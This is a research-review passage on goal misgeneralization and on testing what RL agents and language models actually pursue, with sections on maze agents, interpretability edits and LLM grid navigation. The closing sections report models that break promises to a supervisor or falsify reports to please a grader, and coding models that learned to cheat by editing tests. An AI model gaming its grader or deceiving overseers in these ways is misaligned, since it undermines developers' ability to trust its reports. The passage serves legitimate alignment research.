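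The evidence therefore suggests that the agent travelled flexibly to the corner, but the corner may not have been its goal. The agent could have been pursuing cheese and treated the corner as the place to find it, like the person searching a drawer for keys that are in the car. Or it might have been unable to recognise cheese anywhere else.

In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues put the cheese at random within a region around the corner, and varied the region's size from 1 to 16. In a five-by-five region with every square open, the cheese is in the corner itself in only one maze in 25, so an agent must respond to the cheese as well as the place to do well in training. As the region grew, agents got better at finding cheese anywhere in the maze, but location still influenced them until the region was quite large. For agents trained on regions of intermediate size, "cheese, if it is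 near the corner" may describe the goal better than either "cheese" or "the corner".

An experimenter could also give the agent a memory and watch what it does when it finds the corner empty. If it searched the rest of the maze, its goal was probably the cheese, but if it stayed, the corner would be the more likely goal. Other researchers have changed the activity inside such a network, which provides a different kind of evidence.

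### A yellow gem or a red line

In a second maze task, the reward was at a yellow diagonal line in a random place. For the test, Langosco and colleagues replaced the line with two objects, a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent occasionally got stuck in a corner, but it usually went to the gem. It did so in 89% of 102 runs, not counting those in which it had to pass through the red line to get there. An agent with no preference would almost never choose one object so often, and the true rate is probably between 82% and 94%.

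The line had no usual place in training, so neither a remembered location nor a habit of moving in one direction can explain the result. The agent had to pick out an object and find its way to it through an unfamiliar maze, which is good evidence that it was heading for that object.

The result is much weaker evidence that the agent had the wrong goal. Neither test object is a yellow line, and the training reward doesn't determine which of the two the designers would have wanted. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization if the agent is meant to collect lines and not gems, but the agent did well if it is meant to collect yellow things.

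The experiment also doesn't show whether the agent preferred the gem to the line or just didn't respond to the line. Testing the agent in a maze containing only the red line would help separate these explanations. If the agent went to the line, the 89% would reflect a preference between two things it pursues. If it wandered, its goal may only have been "something yellow".

### Surplus keys and surplus shields

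In the keys-and-chests task, an agent moves through a maze and earns a reward for each chest it opens. Opening a chest uses up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. In the test mazes, Langosco and colleagues' agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

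This comes close to a devaluation test. With three chests and six keys, the fourth key is useless, and an agent that valued keys only as a means of opening chests would leave it. The result is evidence that the agent doesn't keep track of what keys are for. But the agent could either want keys for their own sake or have a habit of going to the nearest key and turning to chests when there is no key to fetch. This habit would have worked very well in training, where keys were scarce. Like the drive to the old office, it would still involve steering, since the agent has to do some route-finding to reach a key in a new maze.

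The top-right corner of the screen, outside the maze, shows the keys the agent is carrying. Occasionally the agent spent the rest of a run trying to reach those pictures instead of opening the remaining chests. It already owned those keys, so this behaviour fits a habit of approaching anything that looks like a key better than a goal of owning as many keys as possible. The agent probably had little chance to learn in training that the pictures were out of reach, because there were plenty of chests to use keys on and keys would rarely have piled up.

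Training also gave the agent little reason to hurry. With the same discount as in CoinRun, a 50-step detour to a useless key lowers the value of later chests by only about 5%. An agent that cared only about chests might make some of the same detours if it had not learned to avoid such small losses.

Shah and colleagues ran a similar experiment that includes a useful baseline. On a 14 by 14 grid, an agent earned 1 point for each apple and lost 1 whenever a monster caught it without a shield. If a monster ran into a shielded agent, both the monster and the shield disappeared. One group of agents trained on runs of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present. In test runs of 200 steps, these agents often destroyed all the monsters, which made shields useless, but they kept collecting shields and so gathered fewer apples.

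Once the monsters were gone, agents trained on runs of 100 or 200 steps collected shields at about the same rate as a random agent, which picks them up only by accident. Agents trained on shorter runs collected more. Shah and colleagues place their goal in the middle of a spectrum, between always preferring shields and preferring them only while there are monsters. As with the keys, a habit of fetching shields would explain the extra shields about as well as a desire for them.

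### Following the wrong partner

For the partner-following example, Shah and colleagues used an existing agent, MEDAL-ADR, rather than designing one to go wrong. They tested it in simulated worlds 32 metres square, each with five target spheres and a new arrangement of obstacles, and ran 100 trials with each kind of partner. When its partner always went to a wrong sphere next, the agent scored far worse than a random policy would have.

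No stored route could have produced this, because the obstacles changed from one world to the next. The agent's frozen weights don't explain its failure to adapt either, because it received its past reward as an observation and so had the information it needed to detect that the spheres were lowering its score. It kept following its partner anyway, which is strong evidence that "earn reward" was not the goal governing its behaviour while a partner was present.

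A simple tracking rule, such as "stay close to the partner", would explain the result. An agent with this rule would correct its course whenever the partner moved, like the target-seeking torpedo. That would already be a goal by the cybernetic criterion, with the distance to the partner as the controlled variable. The network got no reward for following, but part of its training may have encouraged tracking, since it also had to predict the partner's relative position.

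The agent had learned to do more than track its partner. In training, the partner sometimes disappeared partway through a run, and the agent kept visiting the spheres in the order it had seen. In the test the partner never left, so tracking alone could explain everything the agent did. Removing the partner after it had shown the wrong order once would distinguish tracking from imitation. An agent that only tracked its partner would have nothing to follow, while one that was reproducing the demonstration would continue in the wrong order by itself.

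When Shah and colleagues flipped the same agent's view, it got stuck near the top of the map. They count this as a breakdown of capability, in contrast to its skilful navigation when it followed the wrong partner. But getting stuck isn't evidence that the agent had stopped pursuing anything. If the flip reversed one direction of its steering, each correction would have taken it further from its target until it was pressed against an edge, as with the boat whose rudder works backwards.

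### A looser definition

Shah and colleagues' definition combines the two conditions mentioned earlier. A model is capable of a task if a little tuning, such as a better prompt or brief further training, would make it do the task well, and its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it already does the task well without tuning. Goal misgeneralization then occurs in a test setting if:

- the model is capable of what the intended goal requires,
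- its behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal, and
- its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

They also chose only examples in which the other goal is a non-trivial task and the model's score on it is close to the best possible. This would rule out a model that gets stuck near the top of a map.

Shah and colleagues also give an example without reinforcement learning. They gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as *j* + *o* − 6. Each expression had exactly two unknowns, and the computer in the example asked for the value of each before answering. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns, asking for each value it needed. But when the expression was 6 + 2, it asked for the value of 6 before giving the answer. Shah and colleagues describe its goal as asking the user at least one question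 before answering.

This meets their definition. The model can do the arithmetic, it doesn't keep questions to a minimum, and it performs the task "ask first, then answer" well. The stricter definition from Langosco and colleagues requires a goal to predict the behaviour better than a simple rule does, and here it does not. Suppose that the model's first turn has two options, asking or answering, and that it asks in *k* of *T* conversations without unknowns. The device formula from *Agents and Devices*, adapted to two options, gives

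P(choices | device) = k! × (T − k)! / (T + 1)! = 1 / [(T + 1) × C(T, k)]

The agent formula gives exactly the same probability for the goal of asking and for the goal of answering straight away. The goal and the rule therefore tie, whatever the model does. Recording more conversations of the same kind can't break the tie because they never offer a second way of asking a question. Testing the model with a user who refuses to answer, or who supplies the requested values in advance, would be more informative.

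Shah and colleagues also apply the definition to image classifiers, including one trained to tell wolves from huskies. Every training picture of a wolf had snow in it, and the classifier labelled an animal a wolf if there was snow and a husky if there wasn't. They say one can interpret this as the goal of detecting snow. But a program that outputs one label per picture has no route to vary and no setback to overcome, so the tests for persistence and plasticity don't apply.

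At the other extreme, they describe a toy flight-booking program with an explicitly designed goal. The program scores each flight by a weighted sum of its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night, then books the flight with the highest score. The customer's true weights are −1, −5 and −3. In two past bookings, the customer chose a non-stop night flight over a cheaper flight with a stop. From these, the program learns weights of 1, −5 and 2, which explain both bookings as well as the true ones but make it favor expensive night flights. The definition puts this program, which searches for the best score, in the same class as the snow detector.

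Shah and colleagues' definition is looser than Langosco and colleagues' overall but stricter in one respect. Suppose an agent travels expertly to the corner of a maze because it cannot detect cheese anywhere else, and would need long retraining to learn how. It would meet Langosco and colleagues' definition but not Shah and colleagues', because they would call this a capability failure.

### Scoring the proxy goal

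Failing at the intended task is weak evidence for any particular goal, because an agent can fail in many ways. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore also scored their agents on the proxy goal, which they never used in training. The table shows what this adds for the four policies on the training grid. The intended return is 1 for touching the coin, and the proxy return is 1 for reaching the coin's old place. The coin is in the top row throughout.

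| Policy | Intended return, usual start | Proxy return, usual start | Intended return, start moved left and down | Proxy return, start moved left and down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (replay) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B (rightward) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C (old place) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| D (coin) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The intended return only separates D from the rest. A high proxy return from an unfamiliar start identifies C, because an agent that breaks down can't score well on a demanding task. From the usual start, however, the replay and the rightward rule score as well as C does, so how informative the proxy return is depends on the test layouts.

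Abdel Sadek and colleagues used mazes on a 13 by 13 grid, where each square had a 25% chance of being a wall and the mouse started in a random place. In one task, the cheese was normally in the top-left corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, agents that scored low on reaching it scored high on reaching the corner. They also did well in ordinary levels, so they had not failed to learn. A low cheese score alone would have been ambiguous, because walls made the cheese unreachable even for a perfect agent in about 7% of the levels with randomly placed cheese.

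Random walls and starting squares rule out a memorized sequence of moves, but they do less to rule out a simple rule such as "go up or left, whichever is free". That rule might reach the corner fairly often, because a grid that is three-quarters open has many routes there, whereas each of the 2022 mazes had only one. Scoring the rule on the same levels would show how much of the agents' proxy return required finding a route.

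The proxy was harder to define for keys and chests. Ordinary levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, and test levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. Wanting keys for their own sake could mean several different goals, because the best behaviour depends on how much a key is worth compared with a chest. Collecting keys early isn't always a mistake either, since a short detour for a second key can make it quicker to open the chests that follow. Even with only three chests, there are 21,600 possible orders for collecting three keys and using them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues settled for measuring the average number of keys the mouse was carrying, and took more than three as a sign of excess.

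That number is weaker evidence than the proxy return for the corner. It would also be high for a mouse that picked up keys lying on its way to the chests, or for one that collected keys competently and then couldn't find a chest. Counting only the keys that the mouse made a detour to collect when it already had enough would measure the suspected goal more closely.

### Training against the proxy

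Abdel Sadek and colleagues mainly aimed to prevent proxy goals. A policy's regret in a level is the best possible return minus the return the policy gets. In the training grid, C has a regret of 0 when the coin is in its usual place and 1 when it is in the top row. Ordinary training may not correct this if the coin is rarely in the top row. Minimax regret training adds an adversary that chooses the levels where regret is highest, so against C it would always choose levels with the coin in the top row.

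They prove that a policy within a small margin of the lowest achievable worst-case regret also comes within that margin of the best possible average return on any later mix of levels. The theorem assumes that the policy can see the whole level, that training can include the distinguishing levels, and that the reward is correct in them.

In their experiments, ordinary training on a fixed mix of levels produced the proxy behaviour in the corner task and the keys and chests task until about 10% of the levels were distinguishing. In a third task, where the cheese normally lay on a dish, only about 1% was needed to prevent it. Adversarial training generally needed fewer distinguishing levels. The most flexible adversary prevented the proxy behaviour in all three tasks even when one level in 100,000 was distinguishing, as long as it received the exact best score for each level. When it had to estimate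 that score from experience, it did worse on keys and chests than ordinary training did.

These thresholds also depend on how visible the proxy is. In the dish task, the researchers deliberately encouraged the proxy by marking the dish's position six times in the network's input and the cheese's only once. When they marked each once, ordinary training was fairly robust even with few distinguishing levels.

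For the corner task, the researchers also tested policies on 122 versions of one maze that differed only in the position of the cheese. Some policies found the cheese in most positions but missed it in others. These policies are hard to classify as pursuing either the cheese or the corner, because they seem to pursue the cheese only when it is in certain places. A single average score would hide this pattern.

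### What earlier training leaves behind

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, from May 2026, extends the gem experiment to many more objects and examines how an agent's training history affects its choices. The agents moved through mazes of 8 by 8 squares towards an object with a particular colour and shape. They gained 1 point for reaching it and lost 0.1 for every other step. Twelve agents trained on a single object, and 96 more trained on one object and then a second. A further 190 training histories included a distractor, an object that had no effect on reward.

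After training, the researchers gave each agent a choice between every pair of 24 objects, 276 pairs in all, with 100 runs per pair. They summarised the results with Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. If V is an object's score, then

P(agent chooses a over b) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_a − V_b)/400))

A lead of 200 points, for example, means the agent chooses the object about 76% of the time. Scores calculated from three-quarters of the pairs were tested on the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties, and correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.73% of them. Agents typically didn't pursue most of the objects, so their goal was not simply to reach anything that might end the run.

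Consistent choices are evidence against erratic behaviour, but they don't establish a goal. An agent that approached whatever stimulated its network most strongly would also choose consistently. If red attracts it more than blue, and blue more than black, red will attract it more than black. Travel to randomly placed objects is better evidence of goal pursuit, although these mazes are fairly open, with walls on about a fifth of the squares. The choices mainly help to describe a goal once there is other evidence that the agent has one.

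Shape generally influenced these agents more than colour, the reverse of the gem result. The difference seems to depend on the particular shapes and colours. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, whereas one trained on a red diamond preferred red things and had only a weak preference for diamonds. In a model fitted to the choices, feature strengths were 8.9 for crosses, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamonds and 1.6 for black, also the colour of the walls. The 2022 agent's choice of yellow over a diagonal line may similarly reflect which feature its network picked up most easily. Each agent in the 2026 study was trained from only one random seed, so results for individual agents are less reliable than the overall pattern.

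Earlier goals also persisted. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still valued blue things and diamonds afterwards. An agent trained on a red diamond before the red cross valued red more, and never valued crosses nearly as much as an agent trained on the red cross alone. It could already find the new target by going towards red.

The fitted model predicts choices from an agent's training history alone. Its average prediction error, the divergence between predicted and actual choices, was 0.151, compared with 0.368 for random guessing. A version that used only the last stage of training had an error of 0.204. One that used both stages but ignored their order had an error of 0.153, so the order made little difference overall.

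Agents can keep goals from earlier stages of training, which complicates the usual picture of a proxy goal as something that coincided with the intended goal during training. No blue diamond appeared while the agent was learning to reach the red cross, so an experimenter who knew only about that last stage might vary the cross's colour, shape and position without thinking to test for the diamond.

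## Language-model agents and evidence from inside networks

An agent's behaviour often doesn't show what it is pursuing. For example, a maze agent that heads for a corner may be pursuing the corner itself or the cheese it expects to find there. Some researchers therefore look inside the network. They can decode information from its activity, such as the location of the cheese, and they can change the activity to see whether the agent goes somewhere else.

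### Redirecting a maze agent

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied one of the maze agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained. During training, the cheese appeared at a random spot in the top-right five-by-five region of the maze. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

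Mini and colleagues analysed 5,239 runs in mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner separated at some square. Always predicting that the agent would reach the cheese was right 71.4% of the time, and a prediction based on three distances was right 82.4%. The agent was more likely to reach cheese that was close to the corner, which fits a goal of reaching cheese near the corner better than a goal of reaching either one alone. It also seemed to favour cheese that was close to the fork in a straight line, even when the walk was no shorter. An agent that only wanted to reach the cheese quickly would ignore straight-line distance, because it has to walk around the walls.

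About halfway through the network, its activity consists of 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers that corresponds roughly to a map of the maze. In 11 of these channels, high values appeared wherever the cheese was. To test whether the network used these channels, Mini and colleagues ran it on one maze but replaced the 11 channels' values with those from a second maze. This changed the agent's most likely move at the fork in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

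The true and false positions sometimes call for the same first move, so the 40% isn't the share of mazes in which the agent went to the false position. The 11% shows that the channels carry more than the position of the cheese, because only the rest of the maze had changed. The effects were small when averaged over every free square instead of just the forks. Pasting from a random maze changed the move probabilities by 1.26%, pasting from a maze with the cheese in the same place by 0.88%, and pasting 11 other channels by 0.5% to 0.6%.

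The researchers could also redirect the agent by changing a single number out of 32,768. They chose a place in the maze and set the matching number in one channel to 5.5. The agent often walked to that part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked best for targets near the usual route to the top-right corner. To measure the effect, they removed the cheese and calculated the geometric mean probability of the correct moves along the direct path to each target. In 13-by-13 mazes this was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Because these probabilities are per move, an agent at 0.695 would complete a ten-move path without a mistake only 2.6% of the time (0.695¹⁰), though it might recover from its mistakes. Putting real cheese at the target worked better than any of the edits, so the network must also track the cheese in ways the researchers had not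 found.

The edit probably changed the cheese's position as represented in the network, not what the agent was pursuing. In another experiment, Mini and colleagues recorded the difference in the network's activity with and without cheese. When they subtracted this difference, the agent usually behaved as if there were no cheese. When they added it a second time, the agent was no more likely to go to the cheese. One would expect this if the activity represented the cheese's position and not how strongly the agent was drawn to it.

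Still, the edits are good evidence that part of the network represents a target's position and that other parts steer the agent towards it. The edits worked less well away from the usual route, which suggests that the agent still had a separate tendency to head for the corner.

### Why redirecting is stronger evidence than decoding

A network can carry information that it doesn't use. Suppose that the four policies from the training grid are networks that see a picture of the whole grid. The picture includes the coin, so an observer could probably decode the coin's position from the early layers of all four, although only D needs it. Overwriting information inside the networks would show which of it affects their moves:

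| Information overwritten | A (replay) | B (rightward) | C (old place) | D (coin) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin's position | No effect | No effect | No effect | Heads for the false position |
| Agent's own position | No effect | No effect | Sets off the wrong way | Sets off the wrong way |
| Stored destination | No effect | No effect | Heads for the new destination | No effect |
| Number of steps taken | Jumps to another point in its sequence | No effect | No effect | No effect |
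| Whether a block lies ahead | No effect | Steps round the imaginary block | Changes its route | Changes its route |

*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes intervention-based tests to distinguish systems that store and stabilise information about their goals from systems that only appear to have goals.

Interventions can also mislead. An edit may have no effect because the network also stores the same information elsewhere. An edit with a dramatic effect may have pushed the network into a state it never enters by itself. Mini and colleagues chose the value 5.5 by trying several on one maze, so pasting in values from real runs was the more natural test. Its effects were less striking. A successful edit doesn't by itself show that a system pursues a goal, since overwriting a thermostat's temperature reading would also change what it does. The evidence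 for goal pursuit in the maze agent comes from the variety of routes it takes after an edit.

### A language model in a grid

Arghal and colleagues looked for a similar internal map in GPT-OSS-20B, a language model whose weights OpenAI has published. The prompt showed a whole grid as text, between 7 by 7 and 15 by 15 squares, and asked for one move at a time towards a marked goal. On the smallest grids, 97.3% of the model's moves were on a shortest route, compared with 78.7% on the largest. The model made no wrong moves in open grids, but a third of its moves were wrong in mazes with only one route.

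To test whether the model depended on particular layouts, the researchers reflected, rotated or transposed each grid, or swapped the start and the goal. These changes preserve the length of the shortest route and the number of walls. Across 300 pairs of grids, they found no statistically significant difference in performance. This is limited evidence against a directional habit, because if the starts and goals were already in random places, a habit of moving right would help in some grids and hurt in their mirror images, leaving the average difference close to zero. The size of the differences within individual pairs would be more informative.

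Other grids contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. With no door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. In a third kind of grid, two routes were equally short and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, though this shows attraction to the key only if the model took that route less often when the key was absent.

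The useless key resembles the surplus keys that Langosco and colleagues' agent collected. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games and does not always suppress the association. But the prompt for these grids also included an explanation of how keys work, with emphasis on the need to pick one up before opening a door. An experimenter could remove that explanation to see how much of the attraction to keys came from training.

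### Mistaken maps

An agent with a false belief can look as if it isn't pursuing its goal, so a wrong move doesn't by itself show that the agent has the wrong goal. Suppose policy D's sensors turn the grid upside down. When the coin is in the top row, D goes to the bottom row every time. Anyone scoring D's moves against the coin's true position would conclude that D was avoiding or ignoring the coin, but every move is correct given where D believes the coin is.

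Arghal and colleagues tried to recover the language model's map with probes, which are small classifiers trained to read information from a network's activity. Given the activity and a square's coordinates, a probe classified the square as holding the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. The best type of probe was right about 70% of the time, while a simpler, linear type never reached 40%. The recovered maps were blurred because the probe found most goals but also labelled several squares around them as goals. The square rated most likely to be the goal was the true goal in 80% of the smallest grids and 20% of the largest, though the average error stayed below two squares.

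They then checked the model's moves against this map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the true grid were right on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many apparent failures come from inaccurate beliefs and not from a lack of goal-directedness. But they also report the reverse figure, the share of moves that were wrong on the decoded map but right on the true grid. This was 86.6% on the smallest grids and 61.1% on the largest. Combining the model's accuracy on each map with the share of wrong moves that fit the decoded one gives approximate counts for every 1,000 moves:

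| The move was right on | 7-by-7 grids | 15-by-15 grids |
|---|---|---|
| Both maps | 888 | 657 |
| The true grid only | 85 | 130 |
| The decoded map only | 13 | 128 |
| Neither | 14 | 85 |

If the decoded map matched the model's beliefs exactly, and the model always acted on them, every move that was right on the true grid would also be right on the decoded map. In the largest grids, though, as many moves were right only on the true grid as were right only on the decoded map. Some of the moves that were right only on the true grid must reflect errors by the probe. Chance also plays a part, because two of the four moves often bring an agent closer to its target, so even an unrelated map would make many wrong moves look right. A useful control would be to shift the goal on the true map by a square or two in a random direction and count how many wrong moves then became right. Without that control,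 the results make it plausible that false beliefs explain some of the errors, but don't show how many.

The decoded map predicted the moves better than the true grid when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal. They interpret this as a sign that the model plans under uncertainty. But allowing more positions makes more moves count as correct, regardless of what the model represents internally.

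Arghal and colleagues also used probes to decode the model's upcoming moves. The probes predicted the next move correctly 41.5% of the time before the model had written any reasoning, and 66.5% of the time afterwards. The best result for predicting all of the next five moves was 7.3%, compared with 0.1% for random guessing, which is an easy baseline to beat because routes often continue in a straight line.

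Their attempts to redirect the model were much less successful than those of Mini and colleagues. They ran the model on a second grid, with the agent or the goal in a different place, and pasted activity from that run into the original one. Pasting it into a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, even at the positions in the text where the probes had worked. The move always changed when they pasted it into every layer, but replacing every layer's activity for the text of the grid is close to showing the model the other grid, so this result reveals little about how the model uses its map. Pasting into a single layer may have failed because the information is spread over many layers, or because the model does not use the copy that the probes read.

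### Inability and lack of pursuit

A wrong map is one reason that an agent may fail at a goal it is pursuing. It may also lack a skill. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate inability from lack of pursuit by comparing what a model achieves with what its own abilities would allow:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result possible with the model's abilities − random result)

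In one of their tasks, the model must build the tallest possible two-block tower in a simulated world. The blocks are between 5 and 10 centimetres high. The model can measure them as often as it likes, but each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. A single measurement of an 8-centimetre block is therefore typically off by about 0.8 centimetres, and the average of 16 measurements by about 0.2.

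Two blocks picked at random give a tower of 15 centimetres on average. Suppose a model could reach 17 centimetres if it measured as well as it can, but its towers average 16. Its goal-directedness is (16 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.5. A model that measures too poorly to do better than 16 would score 1 for the same towers.

To estimate what a model can do, Everitt and colleagues ask it only to find the height of one block and record its errors. They then simulate an agent that makes errors of that size and always picks the two blocks it measures as tallest. They estimate other skills, such as planning and building, in similar ways.

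None of the models tested in spring 2025 clearly used all its abilities in every task, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one only once. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a given arrangement of blocks, but did no better than the other models when they also had to choose the arrangement. The length of the text didn't explain the drop in measuring. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but it still did much worse than its abilities allowed.

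These results are good evidence that poor measuring skill didn't cause the poor towers, but they don't show why the models stopped measuring. A model may follow a routine of measuring everything once, or its training may have given it a competing goal, such as finishing quickly. An experimenter could vary how noisy the measurements are. A model pursuing taller towers should measure more often when the noise matters more, while a model following a fixed routine would measure the same number of times.

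### Drift over long runs

A model may also start out pursuing a goal and later stop. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025), four language models each managed a simulated share portfolio with a goal set by the prompt, such as reducing the emissions of the companies in the portfolio. The researchers measured drift by comparing how much of the available money a model invested in companies that suited its goal with how much it invested in them in an undisturbed run. A model that put 80% of its money into such companies when undisturbed and 60% in the test had a drift score of 0.2.

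In the hardest tests, the model first had to pursue profit so that it could reduce emissions later, then return to its original goal. Most models drifted more the longer the profit phase lasted. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought more unsuitable shares than in undisturbed runs, although after 64 rounds it sometimes failed to sell a few it already owned. The models generally drifted more by failing to sell than by buying.

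A model that keeps buying profitable shares may have adopted profit as a goal, or it may be repeating the pattern of its earlier actions. To find out which, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with other text. When they used filler of the same length, drift was mostly low. When they kept the user's messages but replaced the model's earlier responses with meaningless strings, drift rose with the number of strings. Repetition is the more likely explanation, because the strings contained no profit-seeking for the model to adopt. But a model that copies meaningless strings also stops placing trades, and the drift score counts that as heavily as buying the wrong shares. High scores in this test may therefore reflect a capability failure more than a change of goal. The researchers call the evidence only suggestive.

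### Following the decisive fact

An action that serves a goal should change when a relevant fact changes and stay the same when an irrelevant one does. *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (Jia, 2026) tests language models for both properties. Each model chooses one of six actions, such as option A, option B or a veto. One field in the prompt contains the fact that should decide the choice, and the rest of the prompt is background.

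In one experiment, two models chose correctly every time, whether they saw the full description or only the decisive field. An irrelevant suggestion never misled them. When they saw only the background, they were right 3.3% of the time. In a larger experiment, removing the decisive information reduced another model's accuracy from 99.8% to 3.7%.

Most of these results would also fit a simple rule, "follow the field". In the experiment with two models, the decisive field named the action to take, so the models only had to copy it, like the mouse that goes whichever way a sign points. When Jia substituted the field from a different case, one model followed it 95.8% of the time and the other 53.3%. An agent concerned with the case in front of it should have noticed the mismatch. Jia doesn't claim that the test reveals agency or an inner mechanism, but the test may still help predict reliability.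 In a separate task, where models had to find the file causing a software fault, adding the test score to other predictors improved forecasts of which attempts would succeed.

In all these studies of language models, the intended goal came from a prompt, so the experimenters knew what it was and the model could reread it before each action. A model that ignores such a goal may be following something it learned in training, but these experiments weren't designed to identify what. A proxy goal learned in training also isn't written in a prompt that experimenters can remove or rewrite.

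### Changing beliefs about the grader

During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a language model's answers, so the model might learn the proxy goal of doing what the grader rewards instead of what its developers or users want. Both goals lead to the same behavior as long as the grader rewards the right things. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them by changing what a model believes.

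Researchers make two copies of a model and train each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents might say that the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another, while the other copy's say the opposite. The documents describe only what each party wants, so they contain no AI behaviour for the copies to imitate. The researchers then compare how often each copy uses one of the styles.

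Teaching only the grader's preference would not have been enough, because a model that wants to please users might infer that they like whatever the grader likes. The researchers also kept the preferences out of the prompt, because a capable model might disbelieve them or recognise a test. They first tried the method on three models, one trained to please the grader, one the users and one OpenAI's leadership. It identified the right party in most cases, but in three of the four tests the model trained to please users appeared to lean slightly towards the grader.

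Højmark and colleagues then studied copies saved at four stages of a training run of OpenAI's o3, a run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it needed the tool to complete its task. Before the test, the documents told one copy that the grader rewarded completing the task while the leadership wanted honesty, and told the other copy the reverse. A fixed disposition to finish tasks or to keep promises predicts the same behaviour from both copies:

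| | Breaks promise if grader wants completion, leadership wants honesty | Breaks promise if grader wants honesty, leadership wants completion |
|---|---|---|
| Always finishes the task | Yes | Yes |
| Always keeps promises | No | No |
| Follows the leadership | No | Yes |
| Follows the grader | Yes | No |
| o3, early in training | 40% | 24% |
| o3, late in training | 87% | 9% |

The belief that the grader wanted the task completed multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 early in training and by about 68 late in training. No fixed disposition explains the late result. The early model was much closer to having a fixed disposition, though both sets of documents made it break fewer promises than before, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty. The same pattern appeared in a second test, in which the model could falsify a report.

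The effect of the documents grew over training mainly when the grader was one of the parties. It changed comparatively little when the researchers set the leadership's coding preferences against those of users or European law, which suggests that the late model hadn't simply absorbed the documents better. Højmark and colleagues also examined two models that outside researchers had trained on coding tasks, both of which had learned to cheat by editing the tests. The grader's preferences influenced code style more in these models than in the original ones, with the average effect rising from 33 to 86 percentage points in one and from 2 to 15 in the other. A narrow habit of editing tests wouldn't explain this, because the documents contained nothing about editing tests.

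This is some of the best evidence that a language model has acquired a proxy goal in training, but it has limits. The results across stages come from one training run, and the documents may have changed the models in other ways. The promise test also resembled situations described in the documents, so the late model may have had little to infer. Some critics consider goal-directedness relative to the observer, and the results here similarly depend on the experimenters, who chose which parties to compare. The method could therefore miss another influence that is stronger than all of those parties.

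Højmark and colleagues also cite some evidence from inside a language model. Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 represents differences in how easy tasks are to cheat at. When its researchers steered the model's activity against its representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its reward in training fell. The model was therefore using this representation, which decoding alone could not have shown.

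Neither kind of experiment shows whether a model seeks the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to itself. It might help to use documents that lead one copy to believe the grader's scores affect its future training and the other to believe they don't. If only the first copy sided with the grader, approval would probably be a means.
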